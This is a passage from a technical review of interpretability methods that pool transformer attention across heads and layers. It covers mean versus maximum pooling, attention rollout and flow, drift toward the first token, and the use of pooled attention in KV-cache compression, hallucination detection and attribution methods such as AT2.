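| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

On the mean-pooled map, the sink dominates and Y is more than three times as bright as X. A reader who ignores the sink will conclude that the layer attends mostly to Y, although no head puts more than a tenth of its weight on Y. On the maximum-pooled map, X is as bright as the sink and nine times as bright as Y. The reader will conclude that the link to X is strong and could easily assume this is true of the whole layer, when it is true of only one head. The minimum-pooled map shows only Y, the one token that all the heads attend to, though weakly.

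Deleting the sink changes these pictures, and the result depends on when the researcher does it.

| After deleting the sink | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renormalise each head, then take the mean | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Take the mean, then renormalise | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Renormalise each head, then take the maximum | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Take the maximum, then renormalise | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the researcher renormalises each head first, the 31 heads that had a tenth of their weight on Y now have all of it there. The layer then appears to attend almost entirely to Y under the mean, and some head appears to attend exclusively to Y under the maximum. If those 31 heads are idle, both impressions come from the small remainder of weight they leave on Y. Pooling before renormalising keeps that remainder small relative to the one active head's weight, which is why X rises from 0.03 to 0.22 under the mean.

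Entropy weighting does not increase X's pooled weight here. All 32 heads split their attention 0.9 to 0.1, so they have the same entropy and get the same weight, and the pooled row equals the mean. A head that gave the sink all its attention would have an entropy of 0 and would count for more than head 1. Removing the sink and renormalising lowers X from 0.03 to 0.015, because the other 31 heads then have an entropy of 0 and head 1 does not.

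Thresholding removes Y instead. If the researcher sets K = 1 and computes the mean and standard deviation from this row alone, the cut-off is about 0.74 in every head. Head 1 then keeps only X, and every other head keeps only the sink. The average across heads is therefore 0.03 for X, 0 for Y and 0.97 for the sink.

### Strong weights that arise by chance

The maximum keeps a strong link even if it appears in only one head, so it also keeps accidental links. Suppose each head independently has a 1% chance of giving a strong weight to a particular pair of tokens for reasons unrelated to the reader's question. With n heads, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 11% for 12 heads, 28% for 32 and more than 99.9% for 1,024, the number of heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

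Taking the maximum over all the heads of a model therefore resembles searching for a head that shows the expected link. Checking several candidate tokens widens the search. With 32 heads and 20 tokens that could each pass for the explanation, there are 640 head-token pairs, and the probability that at least one shows a link by chance is 99.8%.

Real heads are not independent. If many of them follow the same pattern, they behave like a smaller number of heads. For example, 32 heads in 8 independent groups of identical heads would produce a strong weight by chance 8% of the time. The true rate also varies with the text and the distance between the tokens. In practice, comparing a pair with other pairs is more useful than the formula. If the maximum between "Paris" and "France" is 0.6, but half of the unrelated pairs at the same distance have a maximum above 0.6, then 0.6 is not unusually high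 for that distance.

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) describes an algorithm that does this kind of search explicitly. For each text, it merges the heads by taking the mean, multiplying their maps or picking a single head, and it does the same for layers. It then turns the result into token scores in four ways, such as taking the mean or maximum of each column. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, that makes 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 candidate explanations. The algorithm keeps the one that scores best on a measure of faithfulness. Selecting by measured influence is better than selecting by what looks plausible, but the best of 784 scores will tend to overstate how faithful the chosen map is, so the map needs to be checked with a measure that wasn't used to select it.

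### The order of pooling

To get one score per token, a researcher has to merge heads, layers and often query positions. The order of these steps doesn't matter if every step takes a maximum, or if every step takes a mean and all layers have the same number of heads. If some steps take a mean and others a maximum, the order can change the score.

Suppose that head 1 gives X a weight of 0.8 at one query position and 0 at another, and that head 2 does the reverse. Taking the maximum over heads and then the mean over positions gives 0.8. Taking the mean over positions first gives 0.4 for each head, so the maximum over heads is 0.4. With 32 heads that each give X a weight of 0.8 from a different one of 32 positions and 0 from the rest, the results are 0.8 and 0.025. Both are legitimate summaries, since from every position at least one head attends to X, but no single head does so consistently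 across positions.

In *RePPL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged attention across heads, then layers, then query positions to detect invented answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They tried the maximum, the mean and rollout (described below). From each pooled map they took the rows of the generated answer and the columns of the prompt, and averaged over the rows to get a score for every prompt token. They repeated this for ten sampled answers to the same question and measured how much each token's score varied. Chance links that appear in every sample matter less here than in a heat map, because the method responds only to variation between samples.

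The same choice arises when computing entropy. Averaging maps over a batch of texts first gives too high an entropy for a typical text, so *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* warns against it. The order does not always affect the conclusion, however. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) uses entropy to choose layers in an image segmentation model, and averaging the heads before or after computing the entropy led to the same choice. If averaging first raises the entropy of every layer by a similar amount, the ranking of the layers stays the same.

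### Attention rollout

Averaging a deep layer's attention map with the first layer's treats the columns of both as if they referred to the original words, but the deep layer's column labels are only a rough guide to content. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that averaging blurs the signal and ignores the different roles of the layers.

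Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as an alternative. It traces attention back through the layers to the input tokens. They average the heads in each layer l into one map A_l and combine it with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

N_l = (A_l + I) / 2

The identity stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. If every head simply copied the vectors it attended to, the new stream would be (A_l + I) times the old one, and halving makes the rows sum to 1. For a model with L layers, the rollout is the matrix product

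R = N_L × … × N₂ × N₁

The entry R[t,s] estimates how much of the information at position t after the last layer came from input token s.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that a matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a later position, then sums over all the paths. If token 3 attends to token 2 in the second layer and token 2 attended to token 1 in the first, the product gives token 1 a share at position 3 even if token 3 never attends to it directly. No single map or average of maps can show this indirect link.

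When rows are query positions, the later layer's matrix belongs on the left of the product. The formulas printed in Huang and colleagues and in *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025), which adds gradient-based head weights to rollout, put it on the right. Applied as printed, they would reverse the order of the layers and miss the path from token 3 through token 2 to token 1, because token 3 does not attend to token 2 until the second layer.

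Rollout also averages the heads in each layer before multiplying the layers together, so the product includes every combination of heads across layers. With 32 heads per layer, two layers give 1,024 pairings. Ayyar and colleagues instead multiply the maps of head 1 across all layers, do the same for every other head, and merge the results at the end. They argue that averaging first hides differences between heads. But head 5 in one layer has no special connection to head 5 in the next. Renumbering the heads within a layer changes their result but not the model's output. Their method also misses any path through differently numbered heads, such as head 1 in the first layer and head 2 in the second.

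Other variants use a weighted average. For models that process images and text, *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) weights each head by how strongly it attends to the image.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, raw attention did better, with 0.69 against 0.32 for rollout. Rollout improved on raw attention by much less in DistilBERT, a compact encoder tested on film reviews. There the correlation with the gradient, another estimate of influence, was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13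 for rollout.

Both models were encoders without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout in a decoder would be biased towards the initial tokens. They recommended first normalising for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

Rollout is also harder to apply to some recent decoder-only models. It requires an attention map from every layer that moves information between tokens, and linear-attention layers do not produce one. In models with a learned sink, the attention rows sum to less than 1. If they sum to 0.36, as in the earlier example, each rollout row's total falls to 0.68 after one layer and to about 0.0001 after 24. Adding the missing share to the identity keeps the total at 1. This fits the mechanism because the share that goes to the sink adds nothing to the residual stream.

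### Attention flow

In the same paper, Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the later position. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

In an example with two layers and three tokens, attention is spread evenly over the visible tokens and averaged with the identity matrix. The flow from the last position is 0.50 to token 1, 0.33 to token 2 and 0.67 to token 3. These values need not sum to 1, because each is computed as if the whole network were available for flow to that token alone. Divided by their total, they become 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, close to the rollout values of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 derived below. Deeper networks require a maximum-flow algorithm, because paths share links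 and their flows can't simply be added.

In the verb test, flow nearly matched rollout in the last layer (0.70 against 0.71) and did better in the middle ones. The computation flow needs grows with the fourth power of the text length, while rollout's grows with the square. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason. They also pointed out that Abnar and Zuidema had compared flow and rollout only with raw attention, using relevance measures taken from the models themselves.

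### Why rollout drifts to the first token

The bias towards early tokens already appears in a text of three tokens. With evenly spread causal attention, the rows of the attention map are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Mixing them half and half with the identity gives

N = (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0), (1/6, 1/6, 2/3)

After one layer, the last position draws 0.17 from token 1, 0.17 from token 2 and 0.67 from itself. For two layers, multiply N by itself. The entry for token 1 in the last row is the sum over three paths:

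1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 0.32

The entry for token 2 is 1/6 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 0.24, and that for token 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. Tokens 1 and 2 received equal attention in both layers, but token 1 now has a larger entry than token 2, and more layers widen the gap.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
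| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

One can think of each row of the rollout as a random walk that starts at the query position in the last layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise jumps to a token chosen according to the attention weights. The causal mask prevents it from jumping forwards, so it cannot leave the first token once it gets there. If attention is spread evenly, a walk that starts at the last of 1,000 tokens takes 17 layers on average to reach the first.

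An attention sink speeds this up. If every token gives half its attention to the first token, at least a quarter of the share still on other tokens moves to the first token in each layer, and no more than 0.01% remains on them after 32 layers. Deleting the first token does not help, because the second token then has only itself to attend to and takes its place.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version for models with one head per layer and no residual path. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 1 for every later position, whatever the text. The share of token j is at most a constant times (1 − (j − 1)ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of layers and ε is a small positive number. The proof requires bounded weight matrices and relies on softmax giving every visible token a positive weight, so some attention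 always moves towards the start.

A sliding window slows the drift toward the first token but doesn't stop it, because attention can still reach that token through a chain of windows. If the first K tokens can all attend to one another, as in some models that read the prompt without a causal mask, the attention share settles on those K tokens instead.

Many models encode position in a way that favours nearby tokens, which works against the drift. ALiBi, for example, subtracts m times the distance from each attention score, so weights within a single layer fall with distance. Wu and colleagues found that over n layers, the combined share peaks roughly n / (eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.5, that is about 9 tokens after 6 layers and 37 after 24. Rotary encoding, which most current models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

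Researchers checked the effect of depth by training small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight and return its label. The correct item was equally likely to be in any position. On test sequences with two identical items that had different labels, deeper networks favored the earlier item more strongly.

Rollout's drift toward the first token is distinct from attention sinks, although Wu and colleagues connect their theorem to sinks. The drift comes from multiplying attention maps and occurs even when no head favours the first token. It also occurs in untrained models, whereas sinks form only during training.

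### Rollout with a measured residual share

The influence of input tokens in real models does not collapse onto the first token, so standard rollout must be missing something. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the error to the fixed half-and-half mixing. They replace it with

N_l = (1 − λ_l) I + λ_l A_l

where λ_l is the share due to attention in layer l. They estimate it from the lengths of three vectors, or more exactly from the norms of the matrices that contain them for all positions: the stream before the layer's attention part, the attention output, and their sum.

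λ = (length of the sum + length of the attention output − length of the old stream) / (2 × length of the sum)

If the old stream has length 10 and the attention output has length 1 at a right angle to it, the sum has length 10.05 and λ is 0.05. Standard rollout would set λ to 0.5.

With λ = 0.05 in every layer, 24 layers of even attention on three tokens give a last row of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.44, almost the same as two layers of standard rollout. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows, the rollout still collapses onto the first token if the sum of the λ values grows without limit, as it does with any fixed λ above zero. Later tokens keep part of their share if the sum stays finite.

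They compared three versions of rollout with measured influence in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, they computed how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to small changes in each input embedding, then averaged the results by position. They scored each rollout by how far its shares would have to move to match this profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance was 0.62 without a residual path, 0.60 with half-and-half mixing and 0.09 with the measured λ. Half-and-half mixing, the standard way of adding the identity, therefore made almost no difference at the depth of current models. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle.

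This result concerns average positions, not particular words. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the preference for nearby tokens. The distances still ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. A rollout can therefore reproduce the average influence profile without using the text, so a good match is no evidence that it identifies the right words in a given prompt. For the models with rotary encoding, the calculation also included the value vectors and output matrices, so its success there does not show that attention weights alone are enough.

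*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found the U-shape in untrained models. In these models, queries and keys are unrelated and attention is close to even, so the three-token calculation above approximates their behaviour on a small scale. Chowdhury derived exact formulas for any sequence length and depth and compared them with a randomly initialised 24-layer Qwen2 model. Across positions, predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary encoding hardly changed the profile. Training kept the U-shape and added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, those peaks appeared at the boundaries between excerpts.

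One should therefore expect a rollout of any text to be bright at the start and end. One way to correct for this, and to carry out the normalisation that Abnar and Zuidema recommended, is to compute a second rollout from even attention with the same mixing and divide the first by it. Suppose that two layers of standard rollout give three tokens 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Token 1 has the highest value, but dividing by the baselines of 0.319, 0.236 and 0.444 gives 1.25, 1.27 and 0.68, which puts token 2 slightly above token 1. With half-and-half mixing, the correction becomes unreliable at realistic depths. After 24 layers the baseline for token 3 is only 0.0001, so a tiny increase in its rollout value can make the ratio very large.

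## Tests of mean against maximum

To learn which pooling rule works better, researchers have to change only the rule and measure the result, which few have done. Most comparisons come from people who merge heads to save memory or to detect invented answers, and they measure how well the finished system performs. None of these tests shows that a pooled attention map explains an output.

### Choosing which tokens to keep in memory

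While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. To save memory, some systems score each token by the attention it receives and delete the keys and values of the lowest-scoring tokens. With grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the system has to merge their attention weights into a single score per token.

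Suppose seven query heads share a set of cached tokens, and the cache has room for one more. Token A gets a weight of 0.50 from one head and nothing from the other six. Token B gets 0.10 from all seven. Ranking by maximum weight keeps A (0.50 against 0.10), and ranking by mean weight keeps B (0.10 against 0.07).

Which choice does less damage depends on how the heads' losses combine. If a head gives a token the weight w and the system deletes that token, the softmax shares w among the remaining tokens, and the head's weighted sum changes by

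w (v − u)

where v is the deleted token's value vector and u is the weighted average of the others. Assume that v − u has length 1 in every head and that the output matrices preserve lengths. If the heads' changes all point the same way in the residual stream, losing B costs 0.70 and losing A costs 0.50, so the mean chose correctly. If they are at right angles to one another, losing B costs only √7 × 0.10 = 0.26, and the maximum chose correctly. Real heads could fall anywhere between these cases, so the question needs an experiment.

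The usual argument for the maximum is that a token should stay in the cache if any one head relies on it strongly. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *KVpop*, where they train a small scorer to predict how much attention a token will receive once it is no longer among the most recent 256. Their training target averages the weights from all later positions for each query head, then takes the maximum over the heads that share the keys. They add that the mean may be preferable when broad usefulness across heads matters more than the rare needs of one head. With the maximum, Qwen3-8B kept its full-cache average of 0.43 on competition mathematics after the cache was cut by 88%. This result covers only the maximum, so it doesn't show whether the mean would do better or worse.

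Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *R-KV*, tried both the mean and the maximum. Their method compresses the cache of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Earlier methods such as SnapKV mostly averaged over the query heads in a group. Cai and colleagues expected the maximum to preserve each head's most important tokens better, and they report that it improved performance, but they give no figures for that comparison. In a test of the two full methods, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a cache of 1,024 tokens scored 45.3% with R-KV and 15.7% with SnapKV on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But R-KV also penalises repetitive tokens, so the pooling rule may account for little of that gap.

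R-KV also takes its maximum over raw scores, before the softmax, rather than over attention weights. If two heads score tokens X and Y at (4, 0) and (0, 4), the maximum is (4, 4), and the softmax gives each token 0.50. Adding 10 to both scores in the second head leaves its attention map unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, but the maximum becomes (10, 14) and X's share falls to 0.02. The result in R-KV is therefore weak evidence about taking the maximum of a set of heat maps.

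*SGD-KV* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers. It compares three ways of combining attention within a group of heads, using a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which has 28 query heads per layer in groups of seven. The paper first scores each head by how strongly it attends to a keyword in the source text while the model writes that keyword in a summary. Two of the methods multiply each head's attention by its score, then take the mean or the maximum across the seven heads. The third uses the attention of the highest-scoring head for all seven. The tests kept a quarter of the cache and used MRCR, a benchmark that requires the model to retrieve information from long conversations.

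| MRCR accuracy (%) | Full cache | No head scores | Weighted mean | Weighted maximum | Top head only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8k tokens | 99.2 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 16k | 98.2 | 83.7 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 86.4 |
| 32k | 96.0 | 81.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| 64k | 95.0 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| 128k | 96.4 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| 256k | 88.6 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 82.1 |
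| 512k | 63.8 | 48.9 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 49.9 |

The maximum beat the mean at all seven lengths, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. At 8k tokens, the single top head did slightly better than either. If the two rules were equally good and the lengths were independent tests, the same rule would score higher at all seven about once in 64 times. All seven tests used the same model and the same kind of task, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

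The pooling rule mattered less than the head scores. Weighting the heads by their scores and taking the mean gained 3.9 points on average over the version without head scores, and switching from the mean to the maximum gained another 1.7. The best rule takes the maximum after weighting the heads, so a head with a strong but irrelevant attention weight has little effect if its score is low. This reduces the risk of accidental links.

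Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025), in *KVCompose*, found a case in which the mean did better than the maximum. They compared scoring tokens by the attention they receive from a later question, when that question is available, with scoring them by the attention between tokens in the text, when it is not. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on about 650 questions from Ruler-4096, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks on texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

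Akulov and colleagues' method merges weights in three steps: across query positions, across the query heads in a group, and across groups to divide the memory among layers. For the first step, the maximum was better whether or not the question was known. For the other two, the mean was best when the question was unknown, and the maximum was slightly better when it was known. They show these results as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to state. They also add the average over all groups to each token's score, so even their version with the maximum includes some averaging across heads. Adding this average raised accuracy, most clearly for Qwen2.5-7B with a known question.

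The words "mean" and "maximum" describe only one step in each of these methods, and the other steps differ.

| Study | Across query positions | Across query heads that share keys | Finding on that second step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues | Mean over the last 8 tokens | Maximum of raw scores | Maximum better, no figures |
| Akulov and colleagues | Maximum | Both tried | Mean better if the question is unknown, maximum slightly better if known |
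| Liu and colleagues | Sum over the last 128 tokens | Both tried, with head scores | Maximum better by 0.6 to 2.4 points |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | Mean over later tokens | Maximum | A reason, but no measurement |

A rule that keeps the right tokens may still rank them badly. A rule that keeps a quarter of a 128,000-token cache retains about 32,000 tokens on average for each set of keys and values. Two rules can differ in accuracy only if they disagree about which tokens to keep. Someone reading a heat map usually cares about the brightest five or ten tokens, and both rules would keep those even if they ranked them in very different orders.

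In another experiment, Akulov and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector, which should bring the score closer to what the token contributes to the head output. Value lengths in their models varied by a factor of up to about 100. The change helped Qwen models modestly in some settings but clearly hurt Llama 3.1 8B. A more accurate estimate of a token's contribution can therefore be a worse guide to which tokens to keep during compression.

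### Detecting invented answers

Detectors of invented answers turn pooled attention into a single score for the whole answer. Researchers usually measure how well this score separates invented answers from correct ones with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

The detector by Huang and colleagues combines the variation in pooled attention between sampled answers with the model's confidence in the words it generates. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector worked better with the mean than with the maximum or rollout in every comparison, which they had not expected. With the mean, the AUC ranged from 78.1% on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, to 84.6% on TriviaQA, where it answers general-knowledge questions without one.

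One possible reason is that the maximum varies too little. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads. If at least one of them attends strongly to a token in every sample, the maximum stays high even if many other heads change what they attend to, while the mean changes with them.

In a second test, the raw maximum did better than the mean. Huang and colleagues used the pooled weights themselves as scores, without measuring variation between samples. They masked the lowest 25%, 50% and 75% of the token scores and computed the AUC from the rest. The averages below also include the AUC with nothing masked.

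| AUC (%) | TriviaQA, nothing masked | TriviaQA, 75% masked | TriviaQA, average | SQuAD, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.6 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 51.9 |
| Mean | 60.0 | 57.6 | 59.2 | 52.0 |
| Rollout | 55.4 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 49.0 |
| Variation between samples | 79.7 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 73.8 |

The maximum scores 3.3 points higher than the mean on TriviaQA, and most of that gap exists before any masking. On SQuAD, all three pooled scores are close to chance, so the small difference between mean and maximum is not meaningful. Variation between samples is far more informative than the amount of attention under any pooling rule.

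Huang and colleagues call this a faithfulness test, but it measures whether the scores still detect invented answers after masking, not whether removing the highlighted tokens changes the model's answer. They acknowledge that the highlights do not fully match what a person would expect to have caused the error.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, compared one selected head per layer with the mean and rollout. They built on RAUQ, a detector that Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced the same year after noticing that, in a few heads, attention to the previous token tends to drop when the model is about to make a mistake. RAUQ computes a confidence c for each generated token:

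c[t] = α p[t] + (1 − α) a[t] c[t−1]

p[t] is the probability the model gave to the token, a[t] is the attention weight on the previous token, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Low confidence in one token therefore carries over to the next, especially when the attention between them is strong. In the original version, a[t] comes from the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the previous token. Choosing this head is close to taking a maximum after averaging over positions, but Hajji and colleagues did not test maximum pooling itself.

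| AUC (%) | Selected head | Mean | Rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.39 | 80.08 | 80.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.99 | 80.35 | 80.37 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.00 | 79.65 | 79.75 |
| Falcon 10B | 79.63 | 80.29 | 80.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.42 | 79.11 | 79.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.79 | 76.20 | 76.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-contradictory passages only | 70.92 | 69.59 | 68.52 |

The first six rows cover all the datasets together. The mean beat the selected head on five of the six models, but always by less than one point. Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximise the AUC on several of the evaluation datasets, and differences this small could come from that choice. On passages that contradict themselves, the selected head beat the mean by 1.3 points.

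They also replaced a[t] with the average weight on all earlier tokens. On the contradictory passages, this raised the selected head to 72.2% and the mean to 70.3%. That improvement is hard to attribute to where the heads attend. A row's weights sum to 1, so if a head gives little weight to the current token, its average over n earlier tokens is about 1/n, whichever of them it attends to. With 500 earlier tokens, the average is about 0.002, and the second term of the formula is close to zero.

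### An earlier preference for the maximum in image models

The maximum was already popular for image models. In 2020 Jacob Gildenblat tried rollout on photographs and concluded that taking the maximum over heads and discarding the lowest values worked best. Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek adopted this method in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) for a model that classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, another infection or healthy.

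Researchers compared the maximum with the mean and minimum on 300 images. For each rule, they removed parts of the image and correlated the change in the model's output with the rollout values of the removed parts. The correlation was 0.11 for the mean and minimum and 0.10 for the maximum, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.09. They preferred the maximum because its maps were much simpler, with a complexity score of 0.16 against 0.93 for the mean.

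In that comparison, Komorowski and colleagues discarded the lowest 99% of values after taking the maximum but not after taking the mean, which could by itself explain the simpler maps. They also used the absolute values of the correlations because an attention map is not tied to one class, so even a random map would score above zero on average.

This test comes closest in this section to measuring whether a pooled map explains an output, because it altered the input and recorded the model's response. It showed no useful difference between the rules and a weak correlation for each.

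### When the maximum helps

A common-sense explanation of these results is that the maximum suits tasks in which missing a token does serious harm, while the mean suits estimates of how much the model uses a token overall. This fits the experiments by Cai and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, where a deleted token cannot be recovered. It also fits the main detector in RePPL, which benefits from a summary of many heads.

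The KVCompose results are a problem for this account. The mean did better there, even though losing a token needed for the answer does just as much harm when the question is not available in advance. The difference is probably in how reliable a single head's weight is. When the scores come from the question itself, a strong weight from one head may mark the passage that contains the answer. When they come from the surrounding text, the same weight may reflect that head's processing of an unrelated sentence, so a token that several heads attend to is safer to keep.

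Liu and colleagues scored tokens by attention from the last 128 tokens, which included the question. If this revised account is correct, the maximum's lead over the mean should shrink or reverse when the question is left out. They also ran their method without the question, but compared it with a rival compression method rather than another pooling rule, so the prediction remains open.

The explanation also has to account for why the maximum across query positions beat the mean in both of KVCompose's situations. If single strong weights are unreliable when the question is unknown, a maximum over thousands of positions should pick up many bad ones. The number of weights being averaged may matter more. Llama 3.1 8B has four query heads in each group, so averaging across them reduces a weight of 0.8 from one head to 0.2 at worst. Averaging over 4,000 positions can reduce it to 0.0002, and then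 the token has almost no chance of being kept.

The detection results fit this explanation less well. Missing one token does no special harm in detection, but the raw maximum still beat the raw mean on TriviaQA, and the selected head beat the mean on contradictory passages and on Gemma 2. If the warning signal appears in only a few heads, as Vazhentsev and colleagues observed, averaging should weaken it, but that does not explain why the selected head did not beat the mean on the other five models.

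The memory experiments are also limited as evidence about heat maps because they merged only four or seven heads that share the same keys. Accidental links are far more likely in a heat map that takes the maximum over every head in a model.

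## Choosing and weighting heads

Taking the mean or maximum across heads applies the same rule to every head, although many are idle on a given text or attend to something irrelevant. In Liu and colleagues' cache experiments, scoring the heads first helped more than switching from the mean to the maximum. Some researchers go further and fit a weight for each head, while others keep only a handful. Both approaches need a criterion for judging heads, and that criterion determines what the resulting map is evidence of.

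### AT2: one learned coefficient per head

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) present AT2, a method that estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a response. They judge each head by how well its attention predicts this influence. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football match and answers that a kicker's field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards long. Head 4 in layer 19 attends to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads that they plot attend to unrelated words, and attention averaged over all heads is highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

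AT2 starts by turning attention maps into features. It divides the prompt into pieces, which can be tokens or sentences, and computes for each head h and piece c

a_h(c) = (1/n) Σ A_h[t,s], with the sum over the n tokens t of the response and the tokens s in the piece

For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 1,024 numbers per piece.

To measure influence, the method next drops each piece of each training example with probability 1/2, using a mask that stops all heads in all layers from attending to it. It then records the probability of the original response given the remaining pieces, and repeats this with other random selections.

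Finally, AT2 fits one coefficient θ_h per head, and the score of a piece is a weighted sum:

score(c) = Σ θ_h a_h(c), with the sum over all heads

The fit starts from equal coefficients, which is plain averaging, and adjusts them until the total score of the pieces left in the prompt correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response, log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose one head gives sentence A 0.30 of its attention and sentence B 0.05, and a second head gives A 0.10 and B 0.60. The mean is 0.20 for A and 0.33 for B. If the ablations lead to coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.16, so A now ranks above B.

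Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. After training, AT2 needs no ablations for a new response. The main alternative fits a separate linear model to every response and needs at least 32 forward passes each time for similar quality, so AT2 uses less total compute after about 2,000 responses.

They measured quality in two ways. The first is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the five highest-scoring pieces. A fall of 2.3 means the response has become a tenth as likely. For the second, they removed random sets of pieces and computed the rank correlation between the resulting probabilities and those predicted from the scores. A method that finds the five most influential pieces but orders the rest at random would do well on the first measure but could do badly on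 the second.

The tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini covered news summaries and three kinds of question answering, with 400 examples from each dataset. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and a gradient method, and was comparable to separate linear models fitted with many ablations. Plain averaging did "quite poorly" on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked well. An earlier study by Cohen-Wang and others found that averaging is nearly as good as ablation for some models and very inaccurate for others, so averaging the heads of an untested model may give inaccurate results.

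Part of AT2's lead is to be expected, because it trains on the same kind of random removal that the second measure uses, while averaging and gradients do not. A separate test on 4,000 HotpotQA questions is less open to this objection. Each answer depends on two passages among many distractors, and the researchers kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Answers improved more with AT2 than with averaging or with separate models fitted to 32 ablations.

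Within a model, the coefficients transfer reasonably well. Those from a general set of instructions did about as well as those from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. They don't transfer between models. The large coefficients are in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but are spread across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

A linear sum also cannot represent pieces whose effects depend on each other. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and the response has a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Over random removals, a linear fit to the probabilities gives each sentence an effect of 0.4. The fit correctly predicts that removing both lowers the probability by 0.8, but removing only one changes nothing. When facts matter only in combination, the fit instead underestimates the effect of removing one. Cohen-Wang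 and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that attention relates to the whole distribution over next tokens. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then produces.

### Ranking documents with every head

Search engines offer another way to judge heads. A fast first search returns some tens or hundreds of passages, and a slower model puts them in a better order. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) introduced in-context re-ranking (ICR), which takes that order directly from attention. The prompt contains all the passages, followed by the query. For each head h and passage d, ICR computes

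m_h(d) = (1/|Q|) Σ A_h[t,s], with the sum over the query tokens t in Q and the passage tokens s in d

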